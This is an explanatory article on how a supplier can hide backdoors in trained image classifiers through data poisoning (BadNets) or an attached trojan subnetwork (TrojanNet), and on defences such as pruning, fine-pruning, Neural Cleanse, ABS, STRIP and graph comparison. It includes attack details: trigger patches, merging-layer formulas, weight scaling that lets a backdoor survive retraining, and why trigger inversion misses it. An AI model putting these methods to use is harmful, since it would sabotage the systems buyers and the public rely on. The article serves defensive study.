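# Model injection and trojan merging: how a supplier can hide a backdoor in a neural network

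## Buying a trained network, and what the buyer can check

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a property such as a small patch of pixels that an attacker chose in advance and kept secret. On all other inputs, the network does its ordinary job. A supplier who trains networks for other people is well placed to add a backdoor. The supplier can tamper with the training examples, or build a small trojan subnetwork that recognises the trigger and join it to the benign network, which does the task the buyer asked for. A careful supplier can then merge the neurons of the two, so that the delivered network has the architecture the buyer expected and contains no separate subnetwork.

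People buy trained networks because training is expensive. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that two days before a big machine learning conference's 2017 deadline, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors had hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. Most firms would rather pay a provider to train, adapt or host a model, an arrangement known as machine learning as a service. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Baidu and Microsoft's Azure among the providers. The customer typically specifies the task and the model structure, uploads the data and pays for the computing time, but sees little of the training (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Learning Backdoors*).

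### Neurons, layers and weights

Most of the experiments on backdoors use classifiers. A classifier takes an input, for example the pixel values of an image, and returns one probability for each possible class; the class with the highest probability is its answer. In between sit layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers coming from the previous layer by its own weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For layer $i$ as a whole:

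$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of the layer's outputs (its activations), $a_0$ is the input itself, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

A neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1 outputs $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With more inputs and a more negative bias, the same arithmetic gives a neuron that outputs 0 on nearly every input and responds to one particular pattern. Many ordinary neurons work this way, and so does a neuron that detects a trojan's trigger. This similarity is a large part of why trojans are hard to find.

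A designer normally chooses a network's architecture (its layers, their widths and their connections) before training starts. A training algorithm then sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled examples through the network, measuring the error in the outputs and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An architecture can fit on a page, but the weights may be millions of unlabelled numbers, and no correct set exists for the buyer to compare them with. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observe in *Fine-Pruning* that even an honest supplier may return weights that differ from the theoretical optimum, because training relies on heuristics.

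### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Li and colleagues define a backdoor by comparing two networks. Let $F$ be a benign network and $R$ the output that the attacker wants. The backdoored network $G$ satisfies

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries no trigger} \\ R & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger} \end{cases}$$

Real backdoors only come close to this. Two numbers measure how close: clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the network classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. For images, the usual way to apply a trigger is to overwrite some pixels:

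$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, $p$ holds the trigger's colours, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

An adversarial example also makes a network give a wrong answer, but it does so by exploiting a weakness already present in a network nobody has tampered with. This difference in origin is a safer way to tell adversarial examples from backdoors than the number of images each affects. Wang, Yao and colleagues write in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial modification works on only one image, whereas a trigger works on almost any image, but Gu and colleagues cite universal perturbations, single modifications that cause errors on many different images in an untampered network. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models" and expect backdoors to outlast any cure for those bugs,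 because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat them specially. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency, also lists evasion (fooling a finished model) separately from poisoning (corrupting it during training), according to the OECD.

### Three supply arrangements

What a buyer can check depends on what the supplier hands over.

| Arrangement | Who fixes the architecture | Who sees the weights | Who trains last |
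|---|---|---|---|
| Training to the buyer's architecture | Buyer | Supplier and buyer | Supplier |
| Pretrained network that the buyer retrains | Supplier | Supplier and buyer | Buyer |
| Hosted model, reached only through queries | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |

In the main scenario of *BadNets*, the buyer sends the training data along with the number of layers, the size of each and the choice of $\phi$, and gets back a set of weights. Gu and colleagues let the attacker do anything during training, including setting weights by hand. But the attacker can't add neurons, because weights for a larger network wouldn't fit the buyer's architecture.

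The supplier of a pretrained download has more freedom over the network's structure but less over its final weights. The buyer takes a general-purpose network from an online repository and adapts it by transfer learning, either adjusting the weights or replacing and retraining the last few layers on data for the new task. A backdoor therefore has to survive training that the attacker neither controls nor sees, as one of the *BadNets* backdoors did. A hosted model is the easiest case for the attacker because the buyer only sends inputs and receives predictions. The trojan could be a plainly separate component, and no customer would know.

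"Fully outsourced training" means different things in different papers. In *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra study networks that look for malicious circuits in chip designs. They use the term for cases where the supplier holds the buyer's training data, decides how to implement the model and may hide its inner structure. The buyer uses the model as a black box and deploys it without further validation, so a trojan that goes unnoticed in this case hasn't passed any inspection. Their partly outsourced case is a pretrained model with an open structure, which the buyer downloads and retrains in-house. *BadNets* also describes full outsourcing, but there the buyer specifies the architecture and receives every weight, and can therefore examine the whole network.

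### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

The obvious check is to try the network on examples that the supplier has never had. Gu and colleagues write this as an acceptance rule. The buyer keeps back a labelled dataset $D_{valid}$, measures the accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ of the delivered network $F_{\Theta'}$ on it, and accepts if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The threshold $a^*$ might come from experience with the task, from a simpler model that the buyer trained in-house, or from the service contract.

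To see what the rule can detect, let $q$ be the share of held-out examples that happen to carry the trigger. The measured accuracy is then

$$(1 - q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{accuracy on triggered inputs}$$

The buyer gathered the examples without knowing the trigger, and the attacker picked a trigger that rarely or never occurs by chance, so $q$ is zero or close to it and the second term is negligible. Even if one example in a thousand carried the trigger and the network got all of those wrong, the score would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

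Measured losses in clean accuracy are small too. Wang and colleagues put backdoors into four classifiers and trained a clean version of each for comparison. On German traffic signs, the backdoored network scored 96.51% on clean images against 96.83% for the clean one, a gap of about 40 images in a test set of some 12,600, while the attack succeeded on 97.40% of triggered images. The largest loss among the four was 2.62 points, on a face recognition task. A buyer with $a^*$ set at 95% would have accepted all four. In a handwritten-digit example in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the backdoored network scored slightly higher on clean digits than the clean network did (98.86% against 98.62%), with an attack success rate of 99.86%. Buyers usually have no clean version to compare with, because they bought a network to avoid the expense of training one.

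The buyer also has no realistic chance of guessing the trigger. A four-by-four patch of grey pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about $3 \times 10^{38}$ forms, even with its size and position fixed.

### Data poisoning and model injection

In data poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples, gives them a wrong label and trains the network on the full set. The network then learns the trigger as a feature of the wrong class, as it learns any other feature. In model injection, the attacker trains or builds a separate trojan subnetwork to recognise the trigger, leaves the benign network's training unchanged, and joins the two so that the trojan changes the output only when the trigger is present.

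Pan and Mishra prefer injection. They argue that it doesn't noticeably change the benign network's performance, that it lets the attacker choose the trigger freely, and that a buyer can weaken poisoning by removing noise from the data. The first two advantages are smaller than they sound, because the poisoned networks behind the accuracy figures above also lost little accuracy, and a supplier who controls all of training can choose any trigger for poisoning too. The bigger practical difference is that injecting a trojan subnetwork adds neurons and connections to the architecture unless the attacker takes steps to prevent this, while *BadNets*-style poisoning changes only the weights.

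Node merging combines trojan and benign neurons until no separate component remains. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), sorts backdoors by whether the attacker inserts them in the data, weights or architecture. Model injection can produce a backdoor in the weights or the architecture. If the trojan remains a visible branch, the buyer can look for an architectural backdoor. If it is merged into layers of the expected size, only the weights can reveal it.

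### Checks that go beyond accuracy

Structural inspection means checking the architecture for parts that shouldn't be there, which requires the network's full layout but no data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) recommends rejecting designs with a suspicious direct connection from input to output, and looking for unusual components by eye or with a tool that calculates the range of values each component can produce. Inspection by eye seems to work badly. In a study reported in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Before they knew what the study was about, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one participant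 found it, in one of the two models. Several participants also flagged harmless components, though the sample was small. If the buyer wrote the architecture, the supplier could still have hidden a backdoor in the weights, which structural inspection doesn't check.

Pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean inputs, in the hope that the trigger detector is among them. Liu and colleagues run clean validation examples through the network, record each neuron's average activation, and delete neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. The defender needs the weights, the ability to edit them, and clean data. The first neurons deleted do nothing for either task, the next respond only to the trigger, and the last are needed for the benign task. When pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, attack success fell from 99% to 0% on faces,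 from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks immune, although the traffic-sign attack still succeeded 35% of the time. They also show that pruning fails if the backdoor and the benign task share neurons, so they combine it with some retraining on clean data.

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, works by trigger inversion: it searches for a small change that pushes inputs of every kind into one class. For each label $y_t$ in turn, an optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

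$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

over a set of clean images. Here $f$ is the network's prediction and $x'$ the image with the candidate trigger applied. The first term is small when the network assigns $x'$ to $y_t$, and the second penalises large masks, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. In an honest network, turning every image into a "stop sign" takes a big change. A backdoor is a shortcut, so the target label needs a much smaller one. The method compares the mask sizes across labels and computes an anomaly index, the distance from the median divided by a measure of the typical spread. An unusually small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of infection. All six backdoored networks in the original tests scored above 3, and all the clean ones below 2. The defender needs the trained network, some correctly labelled samples and a fair amount of computing: about 5.2 hours for a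 face classifier with 1,283 labels, before shortcuts. The search also presumes a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, note that such methods fail when the trigger is a change of image style.

Neural Cleanse also struggles with large triggers. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that on one set of small photographs it caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none with larger triggers. Their own scanner, ABS (artificial brain stimulation), feeds in a clean image and varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in that layer fixed, recording the output for each label. A neuron is suspect if some range of activations raises the same label far above the rest for every image tried. The scanner then tries to construct an input pattern that produces those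 activations, and reports a trojan if the pattern sends all the clean images to one label. The buyer needs the weights but only one clean image per label. On 177 trojaned and 144 benign networks, ABS detected over 90% of the trojans in most settings. The paper states that the method assumes stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label. ABS may therefore miss a trojan that acts through a group of neurons, which matters when the attacker can choose how the trojan connects to the rest of the network.

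All of these are out of reach for the customer of a hosted model. STRIP isn't, because it needs only the output probabilities and a small stock of clean samples. It screens inputs while the model is in use. Gao and colleagues take each incoming image, blend it with a number of clean ones (100 in most tests, though 10 sufficed for traffic signs) and submit all the blends. Blending normally muddles a picture, and the predictions become varied and unsure. If the image carries a trigger that works on anything, the network goes on choosing the attacker's class with confidence. The score is the average entropy of the predictions, a standard measure of uncertainty:

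$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$, $N$ is the number of blends and $M$ the number of classes. An image with an unusually low score gets flagged. The user sets the cut-off from clean images alone, by deciding what share of false alarms is tolerable. At 1% false alarms, no triggered image got through in the tests on photographs and traffic signs, and 1.85% did for a small square stamped on handwritten digits. The price is extra computation on every query, 6.1 milliseconds on top of 4.6 in the traffic sign test. STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on certain source classes, a case Gao and colleagues leave to future work. It also gives no verdict before deployment: a backdoored network looks clean until somebody sends it a triggered input.

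## BadNets: a trigger detector trained into the buyer's architecture

The first figure in *BadNets* compares three versions of a digit classifier. The left one is a clean network. In the centre one, the same network runs alongside a second network that only checks the same image for the trigger, a pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner. A final merging layer receives both outputs. It gives the attacker's answer if the second network detects the trigger and the clean network's answer otherwise.

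The arithmetic of such a layer can be very simple. Suppose the benign network gives each class $j$ a score $s_j(x)$, and the trigger detector outputs $t(x)$, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The merging layer could add a large constant $C$ to the score of the attacker's chosen class $r$:

$$s'_r(x) = s_r(x) + C\,t(x), \qquad s'_j(x) = s_j(x) \text{ for all other classes}$$

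The scores differ from the benign network's only when the trigger is present, so clean accuracy is identical. The trigger makes the network choose class $r$ for any image, as long as $C$ is larger than any gap between the scores. The attacker can build and test the two networks separately, and the benign one needs no training on the trigger.

Gu and colleagues reject this design because the buyer has already fixed the architecture. Their digit classifier has 16 filters in its first layer, 32 in its second, then 512 ordinary neurons and 10 outputs. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect a local shape. A parallel detector would need additional filters and neurons, and merging its output would require another layer. The figure caption in the 2019 journal version calls this design, shown in the center, "potential (but invalid)". The network on the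 right has the same layers as the honest one but still gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears.

It wasn't obvious that suitable weights would exist. In one of the digit attacks, the trigger makes the network answer with the next digit up, so a 3 becomes a 4. Gu and colleagues note that the natural way to build this is with three networks: an ordinary classifier, a copy with shifted labels, and a detector that chooses between them. They wanted to know whether one classifier of the original size could perform all three functions.

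### How poisoned training finds the weights

The attacker poisons the training data with triggered, relabelled copies of a random share of the images. Training then looks for weights $\Theta$ that make this total small:

$$\sum_{(x,z) \in D} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), z) \; + \sum_{x \in P} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x'), l(x))$$

Here $D$ is the buyer's dataset with its correct labels $z$, $P$ is the set of images the attacker copied, $x'$ is the copy of $x$ with the trigger added, $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The first sum is large if the network misclassifies ordinary images, and the second is large if it fails to respond to the trigger. The algorithm changes only $\Theta$, so the trained network still has the architecture $F$ that the buyer ordered.

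No one specifies which neurons should detect the trigger. Training can produce a detector within the existing architecture because trained networks usually have spare capacity. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work, unrelated to security, in which engineers deleted a significant fraction of a network's neurons to save computation without compromising its accuracy.

### A common misdescription

Some later papers describe BadNets as a merger of two networks. Pan and Mishra present it as a typical example of model injection. They reprint the figure but omit "but invalid" from the caption, where they object only that the detector in the central design would be easy to identify. Their *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* gives a shorter version of the same account, in which two models are created and merged. *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural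 Networks using Reverse Distribution* (2022) uses "badnet" to mean the separate network that an attacker trains and injects.

Gu and colleagues produced all their working backdoors by data poisoning, not by merging networks, although in one experiment they also rescaled some weights by hand afterwards. *NNoculation* (2020) and *MergeGuard* (2025) both describe this correctly. The mistaken idea that they merged networks probably comes from the figure, where the right-hand network looks like the central design folded into one. The 2019 text is also confusing because it describes an attacker who must "incorporate" the detector and the merging layer into the benign network by changing its weights. That fairly describes what the finished network computes, but no separate detector existed at any stage.

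Given this correction, the numbers below are evidence that poisoning works within a fixed architecture, but not that an attacker can merge two finished networks without damage, which Pan and Mishra's own attack requires.

### Handwritten digits and US traffic signs

The digit experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The honest network classified 99.5% of images correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

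BadNets first trained a network to misread one particular digit as another, and repeated this for all 90 possible pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, these networks got between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean images wrong, against 0.5% for the honest network. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A harder attack made the network read every triggered digit as the next one. That network got 0.48% of clean images wrong, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered ones. So one ordinary classifier could replace three networks, at least on an easy task. Adding more poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly worse on clean digits, but the attack worked with only 10% of the images poisoned.

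The traffic-sign experiments are closer to something a buyer might deploy. Gu and colleagues trained Faster-RCNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and then classifies them, on 8,612 photographs of US roads to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They digitally added the sticker to copies of the training photographs, scaled in proportion to each sign, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

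| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the backdoored networks' average clean accuracy comparable to the honest network's. That is true for the square and flower triggers, but the bomb trigger lowered it by almost three points. The averages also hide a larger loss on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, where accuracy fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. Liu and colleagues report that the inventors of another early backdoor attack had noticed the same tendency and suggested using it for detection. A buyer who tests each class separately might therefore have grounds for suspicion, but without an honest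 network for comparison, it is hard to know whether 76% accuracy on speed-limit signs is due to a backdoor or just the difficulty of the class.

BadNets also trained a second set of networks simply to misclassify stickered signs, labelling each one at random as one of the two wrong classes. With the yellow square, accuracy was 1.3% on stickered signs and 86.4% on clean ones. The honest network's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on stickered ones, because a sticker covers part of the sign.

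Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger pasted into images by software can also work as a physical object, even at an angle the attacker never modelled.

### Neurons that respond to the trigger

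Gu and colleagues then looked for the detector inside the trained networks. In the digit classifiers, they found it in the first layer, where some filters were dedicated to recognising the pixel or pattern.

Visualisations of the traffic-sign networks showed no such filters. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and therefore stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its detector gradually over several layers. They did find dedicated neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer made of filters), where they compared each neuron's average activation on clean images with its average on stickered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not change the other neurons' activations.

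These networks therefore contained something like the central design's separate detector, even though nobody had deliberately built one. Structural inspection still wouldn't find it. Gu and colleagues could identify the trigger neurons only because they had stickered images to compare with clean ones, and a buyer has no stickered images. They suggest that a buyer might instead look for parts of the network that never activate during validation.

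### Swedish signs after retraining

The last experiment tests whether a backdoor survives when the buyer retrains the network. The buyer downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its convolutional layers, and trains the three remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which come in five categories instead of three. Several popular tutorials at the time recommended this method because the early layers already detect useful shapes and retraining only the rest takes little compute.

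The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, 2.2 points better than one retrained from a US network without a backdoor. On signs with the sticker, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The neurons that responded to the sticker in the backdoored US network still responded to it after retraining.

The abstract reports a larger effect, the often-repeated average drop of 25% on triggered inputs. This figure comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Before publishing the US network, the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons so that they respond more strongly to the sticker. With a factor of 20, the retrained network scored 45.1% on stickered signs, 25 points below the honest network on the same images. Its clean accuracy was 68.3%, 4.4 points below the honest network according to the paper's tables, though Gu and colleagues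 report a drop of 3%. With poisoning alone, the sticker lowered accuracy by only 13 points.

The attacker also loses control over which wrong answer comes out. The layers that connected the trigger neurons to a particular class are gone, and the new layers were trained on clean signs, which hardly activate those neurons. A sticker therefore probably sends a strong signal into layers that were never trained on such a signal. Gu and colleagues tested only this kind of retraining. They didn't test retraining that also adjusts the convolutional layers, which the fine-pruning results below suggest weakens a backdoor much more.

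### How people obtained pretrained networks in 2017

The transfer attack matters only if someone downloads the bad network, so Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained networks. It was a wiki page listing 39 models, mostly for recognising images. Each entry typically linked to a GitHub page that gave an address for the weights and, ideally, a SHA1 hash. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the contents.

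Anyone could edit the wiki, so an attacker could add a backdoored model with a valid hash, or point an existing entry at a different page. Someone who broke into the server holding the weights, or intercepted an unencrypted download, could swap the file. The hash would then no longer match, but 22 of the linked pages listed no hash. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned it. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but the lack of comments suggests that few people were checking.

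The 2019 version updates the count to 44 models and reports no hash on 20 of 27 linked pages. Caffe's download script checked hashes correctly, but it failed on 22 of those 27 models, so most users probably downloaded them by hand. Gu and colleagues also tested Keras, another popular framework, which was supposed to check hashes automatically. When they replaced a model's listed hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model because of a bug, which they reported to its developers.

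These counts are years old and may not reflect practice on today's hubs. Gu and colleagues proposed using trusted sources, secure downloads and digital signatures, as is done for ordinary software. These measures stop outsiders from tampering with an honest supplier's model, but they don't protect against a supplier who trains in a backdoor and then signs the model.

### The fine-pruning reply

Two of the three original *BadNets* authors worked on a defence with Kang Liu, who later co-wrote the paper's 2019 version. They started with the neurons that respond only to the trigger. Pruning alone removed much of the backdoor in their tests, and they then asked what retraining would add.

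"Fine-Pruning" reproduced three backdoor attacks by poisoning the training data. In the first, a face recogniser covering 1,283 people identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern made a recogniser of spoken digits classify each digit as the next one. The third used the traffic-sign network with random wrong labels. The paper's defence, fine-pruning, prunes the delivered network and then fine-tunes it, which means continuing to train it on clean examples in small steps.

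| Backdoor | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

Fine-tuning alone often fails because training has no reason to touch a neuron that is silent on clean inputs. Write $z = w \cdot a + b$ for the neuron's input, where $a$ is the list of activations from the previous layer. Training changes $w$ in proportion to

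$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi(z)} \, \phi'(z) \, a$$

For a ReLU, the slope $\phi'(z)$ is zero whenever $z$ is negative. If a neuron's $z$ is negative on every clean example, the gradient for its weights is zero, and fine-tuning on clean data leaves them as the attacker set them. Pruning deletes these neurons, and fine-tuning can then act on whatever part of the backdoor remains. This can't be the full explanation, since fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor.

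The 28.8% left on traffic signs is less serious than it looks, because that attack counts any wrong answer as a success. By the same formula, the sticker would score about 9% against the honest network in *BadNets*. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that makes the backdoor share neurons with the normal task. It defeated pruning used alone but not fine-pruning, although 37% of the effect remained on traffic signs.

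Fine-pruning is also quick, since fine-tuning the networks took only minutes on fast processors, whereas training a large one from scratch could take days. But the buyer needs enough skill to train a network, which is often what the buyer was paying someone else for. A deeper limit is that the attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and might find weights from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proof that such weights don't exist. They had also tested only convolutional networks with ReLUs.

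Later results have been less encouraging. *TARE* (2026), a re-evaluation of backdoor defences, tested whether fine-pruning the last convolutional layer brought attack success down to 5%. It did so in 18 of 32 cases in an early version of the test, where the defender's clean images weren't independent of the attacker's choice of images to poison, and in none once that was corrected. *TARE* also found that the outcome depends heavily on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Fine-tuning with the settings of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, left attack success at 1.5% on the benchmark's own networks and 36.9% on those made for the study. Good results on one set of backdoored networks, including the original three, are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on others.

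Backdoors seem especially difficult to prune from object detectors, as the original traffic-sign result suggested. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried pruning thresholds from 10% to 90% and found none that both removed the backdoor and left a usable detector. On three of the detectors, attack success fell below 50% at high thresholds, but only because the whole detector had stopped working.

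In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), pruning fails for a different reason. The attack poisons training examples without changing their labels, in networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. The network has to learn the trigger with the neurons it already uses for clean examples, so the defender has no idle neurons to delete. Pruning left attack success unchanged in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. *Temporal Poisoning* attributes this drop to chance. It doesn't test the fine-tuning stage, but expects that it would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 results give some reason to doubt this, because fine-tuning worked well on two of the three backdoors that shared neurons with the benign task. Nobody has shown that it would work as well here.

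## TrojanNet: a trigger detector added as extra structure

Gu and colleagues ruled out a separate trigger detector with a merging layer because it wouldn't fit the buyer's architecture. Three years later, Tang, Du and colleagues built roughly that design and named it TrojanNet (*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). They assume an attacker who can add neurons and connections to a finished network but can't retrain it and has no training data.

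A TrojanNet trigger is a patch of four by four pixels, five black and eleven white. There are $\binom{16}{5} = 4{,}368$ such patches. The trojan subnetwork takes the 16 pixels at one fixed place in the image, passes them through four layers of eight neurons each, and ends in one output neuron per trigger. The attacker trains it before attaching it to another network. It learns to output 1 at the right neuron when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere for any other patch, including random pieces of ordinary photographs. Tang and colleagues call the training on these other patches denoising training, and it matters for detection as well as for accuracy.

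The attacker then assigns a trigger to each targeted class and deletes the unused outputs. The layer sizes imply that the full subnetwork has about 39,700 weights and biases, and that a version cut down to 1,000 classes has about 9,400. Tang and colleagues report that the subnetwork is 0.01% of the size of VGG16, a widely used image classifier.

### Why the benign weights can stay as they are

Let $y_b$ be the benign network's list of class probabilities and $y_t$ the trojan's outputs, with zeros for any class that has no trigger. The merging layer computes

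$$y = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\, y_b}{\tau}\right)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and larger numbers get larger probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ sets the trojan's share of the result and must lie between 0.5 and 1; the experiments used 0.7. The constant $\tau$ controls how far apart the final probabilities are.

On a clean image, $y_t$ is all zeros and every benign probability shrinks by the same factor, so the highest one stays highest. When a trigger is present, the trojan adds 0.7 to its class and the benign network adds at most 0.3 to any other, so the trojan's class wins. This works however the benign network computes its probabilities, so the attacker can leave the benign network's weights unchanged and attach the same subnetwork to almost any classifier. Tang and colleagues report that insertion takes a few seconds,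 whereas data poisoning took them about 10% of the original training time per trojan.

| Task | Classes, each with its own trigger | Clean accuracy before | Loss in clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 43 | 97.0% | 0.0 points | 100% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 98.2% | 0.0 points | 100% |
| Faces (Pubfig) | 83 | 87.9% | 0.1 points | 100% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 93.7% | 0.1 points | 100% |

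The paper's text describes the loss as 0% on all four tasks, but two of them had a small loss. Those were also the two where random image patches most often produced some output from the trojan (in 0.12% and 0.15% of cases), so occasional false alarms may be the cause.

Poisoning works badly for attacking every class at once. When Tang and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign network with eight triggers instead of one, attack success fell from 97.4% to 52.3%. TrojanNet's triggers don't use the benign network's capacity, so adding more of them caused no such drop. But the trojan takes its input from a single fixed place, so a trigger elsewhere in the image does little. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by adding another small network to locate the trigger, though this meant still more structure.

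There is also a side effect that the accuracy figures hide. Tang and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.1$ to keep the final probabilities believable, and say that it works well. But with the settings above and $m$ classes, the merging formula as printed can't give a clean image a confidence higher than

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + m - 1}$$

even if the benign network is completely certain. That is 32% for the 43 traffic signs and 2% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A buyer who counts only right and wrong answers would miss this. A buyer who looked at the probabilities would probably wonder why a very accurate classifier was so unsure of itself.

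### Comparing the delivered graph with the specification

Engineers can draw any network as a computation graph, in which the nodes are operations and the edges show which result goes where. Suppose the buyer ordered a plain traffic-sign classifier. In the specification, the image goes into the first convolutional layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last one produces 43 probabilities. A graph with TrojanNet attached differs in several places:

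- It has extra nodes: an operation that picks out 16 pixels, and a stack of tiny layers whose sizes appear nowhere in the order.
- The image feeds two operations instead of one, and the second path reaches the end of the network without passing through any layer that the buyer specified.
- The 43 probabilities go into a weighted sum and another softmax, where the specification has them leaving the network.

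Software can make this comparison by listing each operation, the shape of its weights and its connections in both graphs. This doesn't require guessing the trigger, and a small trojan is no harder to find than a large one. Someone still has to interpret the differences, because tools that convert networks between file formats also rearrange operations for legitimate reasons.

More simply, a buyer who has written the specified architecture in code can load the delivered weights into it. The code will have no parameters that match the trojan's weights. Discarding those weights leaves the original benign network, because TrojanNet never changed it. To identify the triggers, an inspector can run all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ black-and-white patches through the detached subnetwork, which would take very little time.

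To pass this comparison with a separately built detector, an attacker has to merge the detector's neurons into layers of the expected size, as the University of Florida attack does.

### Why trigger inversion misses it

Clean accuracy barely changes, so the buyer's acceptance test has nothing to catch. The failure of trigger inversion is more interesting. The search in Neural Cleanse proceeds by small changes to the pixels, which only works if each one makes a measurable difference to the suspected class's probability. Tang and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified formula for the output of an attacked class:

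$$y = g(x)\,h(x) + f(x)\,(1 - h(x))$$

Here $h$ is the trigger detector, between 0 and 1, $g$ is the output the attacker wants, and $f$ is the benign network. The slope of the trojan's part is

$$\frac{\partial (g h)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,h + \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,g$$

On a clean image $h$ is zero, so the first term vanishes. The second term depends on how quickly $h$ rises when the pixels change slightly. Denoising training pushes $h$ to zero for every patch that isn't a trigger, including patches that resemble one, and Tang and colleagues found that in practice this leaves $h$ with very little slope. The search therefore follows the benign network's slope and finds the same large change it would find in a network without a backdoor.

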